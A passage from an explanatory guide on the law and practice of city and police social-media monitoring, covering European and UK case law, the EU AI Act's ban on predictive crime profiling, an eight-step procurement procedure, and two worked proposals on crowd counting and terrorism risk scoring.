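- Necessity: the monitoring must meet a pressing need, such as preventing violence, that a less intrusive method would not meet.
- Proportionality: the benefit must justify the harm, including the harm to people whom the system wrongly flags.

Glukhin v. Russia (2023) began when Moscow police found pictures on Telegram of a man carrying a cardboard figure of a protester on the metro. They apparently used facial recognition to identify and find him, and a Russian court fined him for demonstrating without notice. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression, since he had protested peacefully and endangered nobody.

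Error rates can affect the legal outcome too. In Ligue des droits humains (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered the automated screening of airline passengers and noted that at least five out of six matches in 2018 and 2019 proved wrong when people checked them. The court allowed the screening to continue under strict limits, including human review of each match and a bar on self-learning systems that change the criteria by themselves. Software that looks for future attackers among a city's residents is unlikely to achieve even one correct match in six.

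### EU rules for police data and AI

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive governs how police handle personal data. Police must collect it for a specified purpose, take no more than they need and set time limits for deleting it. As far as possible, they must keep data on suspects separate from data on witnesses and others, and facts separate from personal assessments. They should therefore not record a risk score as a fact. Police may use data revealing religion, health or political opinions only if strictly necessary, even when the person has made it public. A decision that seriously harms someone can't rest on software alone unless a law allows it and gives the person a right to human intervention. When a city is managing a festival crowd rather than investigating crime, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally applies.

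Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned the use of AI that relies solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data. The act still allows AI to support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

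| Use | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Scoring residents' risk of terrorism from their posts and contacts | Very probably |
| Helping an investigator assess someone whom verifiable facts already link to a plot | No |
| Finding posts that contain threats | Probably not, if the software classifies the post without predicting what its author will do |
| Forecasting crime by district | Generally not, unless the forecast depends on profiling individuals |
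| Counting a crowd | No |

A seller might try to avoid the ban by adding one more piece of data or a reviewer who approves every score. Neither should be enough if the data doesn't link the person being scored to a crime and the reviewer only confirms the profile. The act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence agency may be able to use a system that a city can't.

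Other police systems that assess a person's risk of offending, or profile people during investigations, count as high-risk. The act requires them to have logs, human oversight, accuracy testing and an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, the ban and the data-protection rules apply, but a city that wants the other safeguards now should write them into its contract.

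The United Kingdom has no equivalent ban. Its Data Protection Act 2018 sets rules for police similar to the EU's, and people can rely on the European human-rights test in British courts. Officers who covertly follow a particular person's accounts may also need authorisation under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. In Catt v. the United Kingdom (2019), the European Court ruled against British police for keeping records of an elderly peace campaigner in a database on extremism. A year later, in Bridges, the Court of Appeal found a Welsh force's use of facial recognition unlawful. Officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and the force hadn't done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. A force that lets analysts choose any keywords could also be criticised for allowing too much discretion.

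### An eight-step procedure

An American city can lawfully read most public posts, and a European one needs evidence that its monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Both could use the following procedure before they buy a system:

1. Write down the purpose. State the harm, the place, the dates, who may use the system and which uses are forbidden. "Public safety" would allow almost anything, but an auditor can check "warn stewards when the square is nearly full on 12 June".
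2. Limit the data. Use totals if they will do the job, then posts without names, and identities only for a written reason. Don't buy location records that police would need a warrant to demand.
3. Set an error budget. Decide how many false alerts staff can check and how many innocent people police may contact. If staff can check 50 alerts a day from 5 million posts, the software can wrongly flag at most one post in 100,000. Set limits for each language and district as well.
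4. Run a trial with a stopping rule. Suppose the city requires at least 5 percent of alerts to be correct. If the first 59 are all wrong, it should stop, because software that met the standard would do this badly less than 5 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). It should also stop and investigate after any wrongful arrest.
5. Have a person review each alert. The reviewer should know the language, read the whole exchange and have the power to dismiss the alert. If officers are already on their way, someone must confirm that the cancellation reached them.
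6. Delete the data. Remove unflagged posts within hours and dismissed alerts within a month, including copies sent to other agencies. An independent auditor can keep a small, locked sample for finding missed threats.
7. Give notice and allow appeals. Tell people when police have acted on an alert about them, and let someone outside the police correct or delete the record. If notice would endanger an investigation, a judge can approve a delay with an end date.
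8. Publish an audit every year. Report the numbers of posts collected, alerts, dismissals, visits, arrests and charges. Let the contract end unless the council votes to renew it after reading the audit.

The procedure is for systems that scan many people, and officers don't need a trial before they respond to a specific threat. This addresses an objection police may raise, that the procedure takes too long when lives are at stake. Police may also worry that an audit will teach attackers which words to avoid, so the auditor can inspect the search terms privately and publish only the totals.

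### Proposal one: counting a festival crowd

Suppose a city wants to know when a festival square that safely holds 32,000 people is filling up. A phone operator offers total counts for each 50-metre cell every 15 minutes, with no records of individual phones. The purpose is narrow, and the operator stops supplying data when the festival ends.

The main risk is a bad estimate. If the operator counts 12,000 phones and has 40 percent of local customers, the city will estimate a crowd of 30,000. But if only 35 percent of the people at the festival use that operator, the real number is about 34,300, and the square is already too full. The city should therefore compare the estimates with counts at the entrances. In its error budget, it could allow two needless entrance closures per day and require nine out of ten estimates to be within 10 percent of the count. The estimate of 30,000 is 12.5 percent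 too low, so it would fail. After two failures in a row, stewards should go back to counting by hand. They should watch the narrow alleys throughout, since a cell's total may not show a crush.

Totals can still expose people. If a block contains 43 phones and the same block without one house contains 41, anyone can work out that the house contains two. The operator should withhold totals below 20 and refuse requests for overlapping areas.

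No court has applied Chatrie to totals like these, but they are very different from a record of one person's movements. In Europe, the operator must still follow privacy law when it produces them. The city should approve this proposal for the festival only. If police later want to know which phones were in the square, they would need a different system and, in the United States, normally a warrant.

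### Proposal two: scoring every resident for terrorism

Suppose a seller offers to score the posts of all one million accounts in the city for terrorism risk. The aim is legitimate, but the proposal isn't limited to a suspect or event and has no end date. The city also can't limit the data, because the system depends on collecting everyone's posts, including what they reveal about religion and politics.

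With ten attackers among the million accounts, half the alerts would be correct only if the software wrongly flagged no more than about nine harmless accounts. To show with 95 percent confidence that it met this limit, a tester would have to run it on about 333,000 harmless accounts without a single false alarm. The city would have to monitor a third of its accounts just to test the false-positive rate. Human review wouldn't solve this problem, because reviewers can seldom tell from posts who will attack. Appeals would do little for residents who had to disprove a prediction about their own future.

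In the EU, the AI Act's ban very probably covers this proposal, and the city would struggle to show that the system was necessary or proportionate. In the United States, the city might be free to read and score the posts, and residents who only feared the system would find it hard to sue, so the council's vote could be the only effective check.

The council should reject the proposal without a trial. It could spend the money on trained staff who assess people reported by relatives, teachers or other users, and on short searches for explicit threats against particular events. These measures would miss an attacker whom nobody reports and who posts no threat, but nobody has shown that the software would find such an attacker either.
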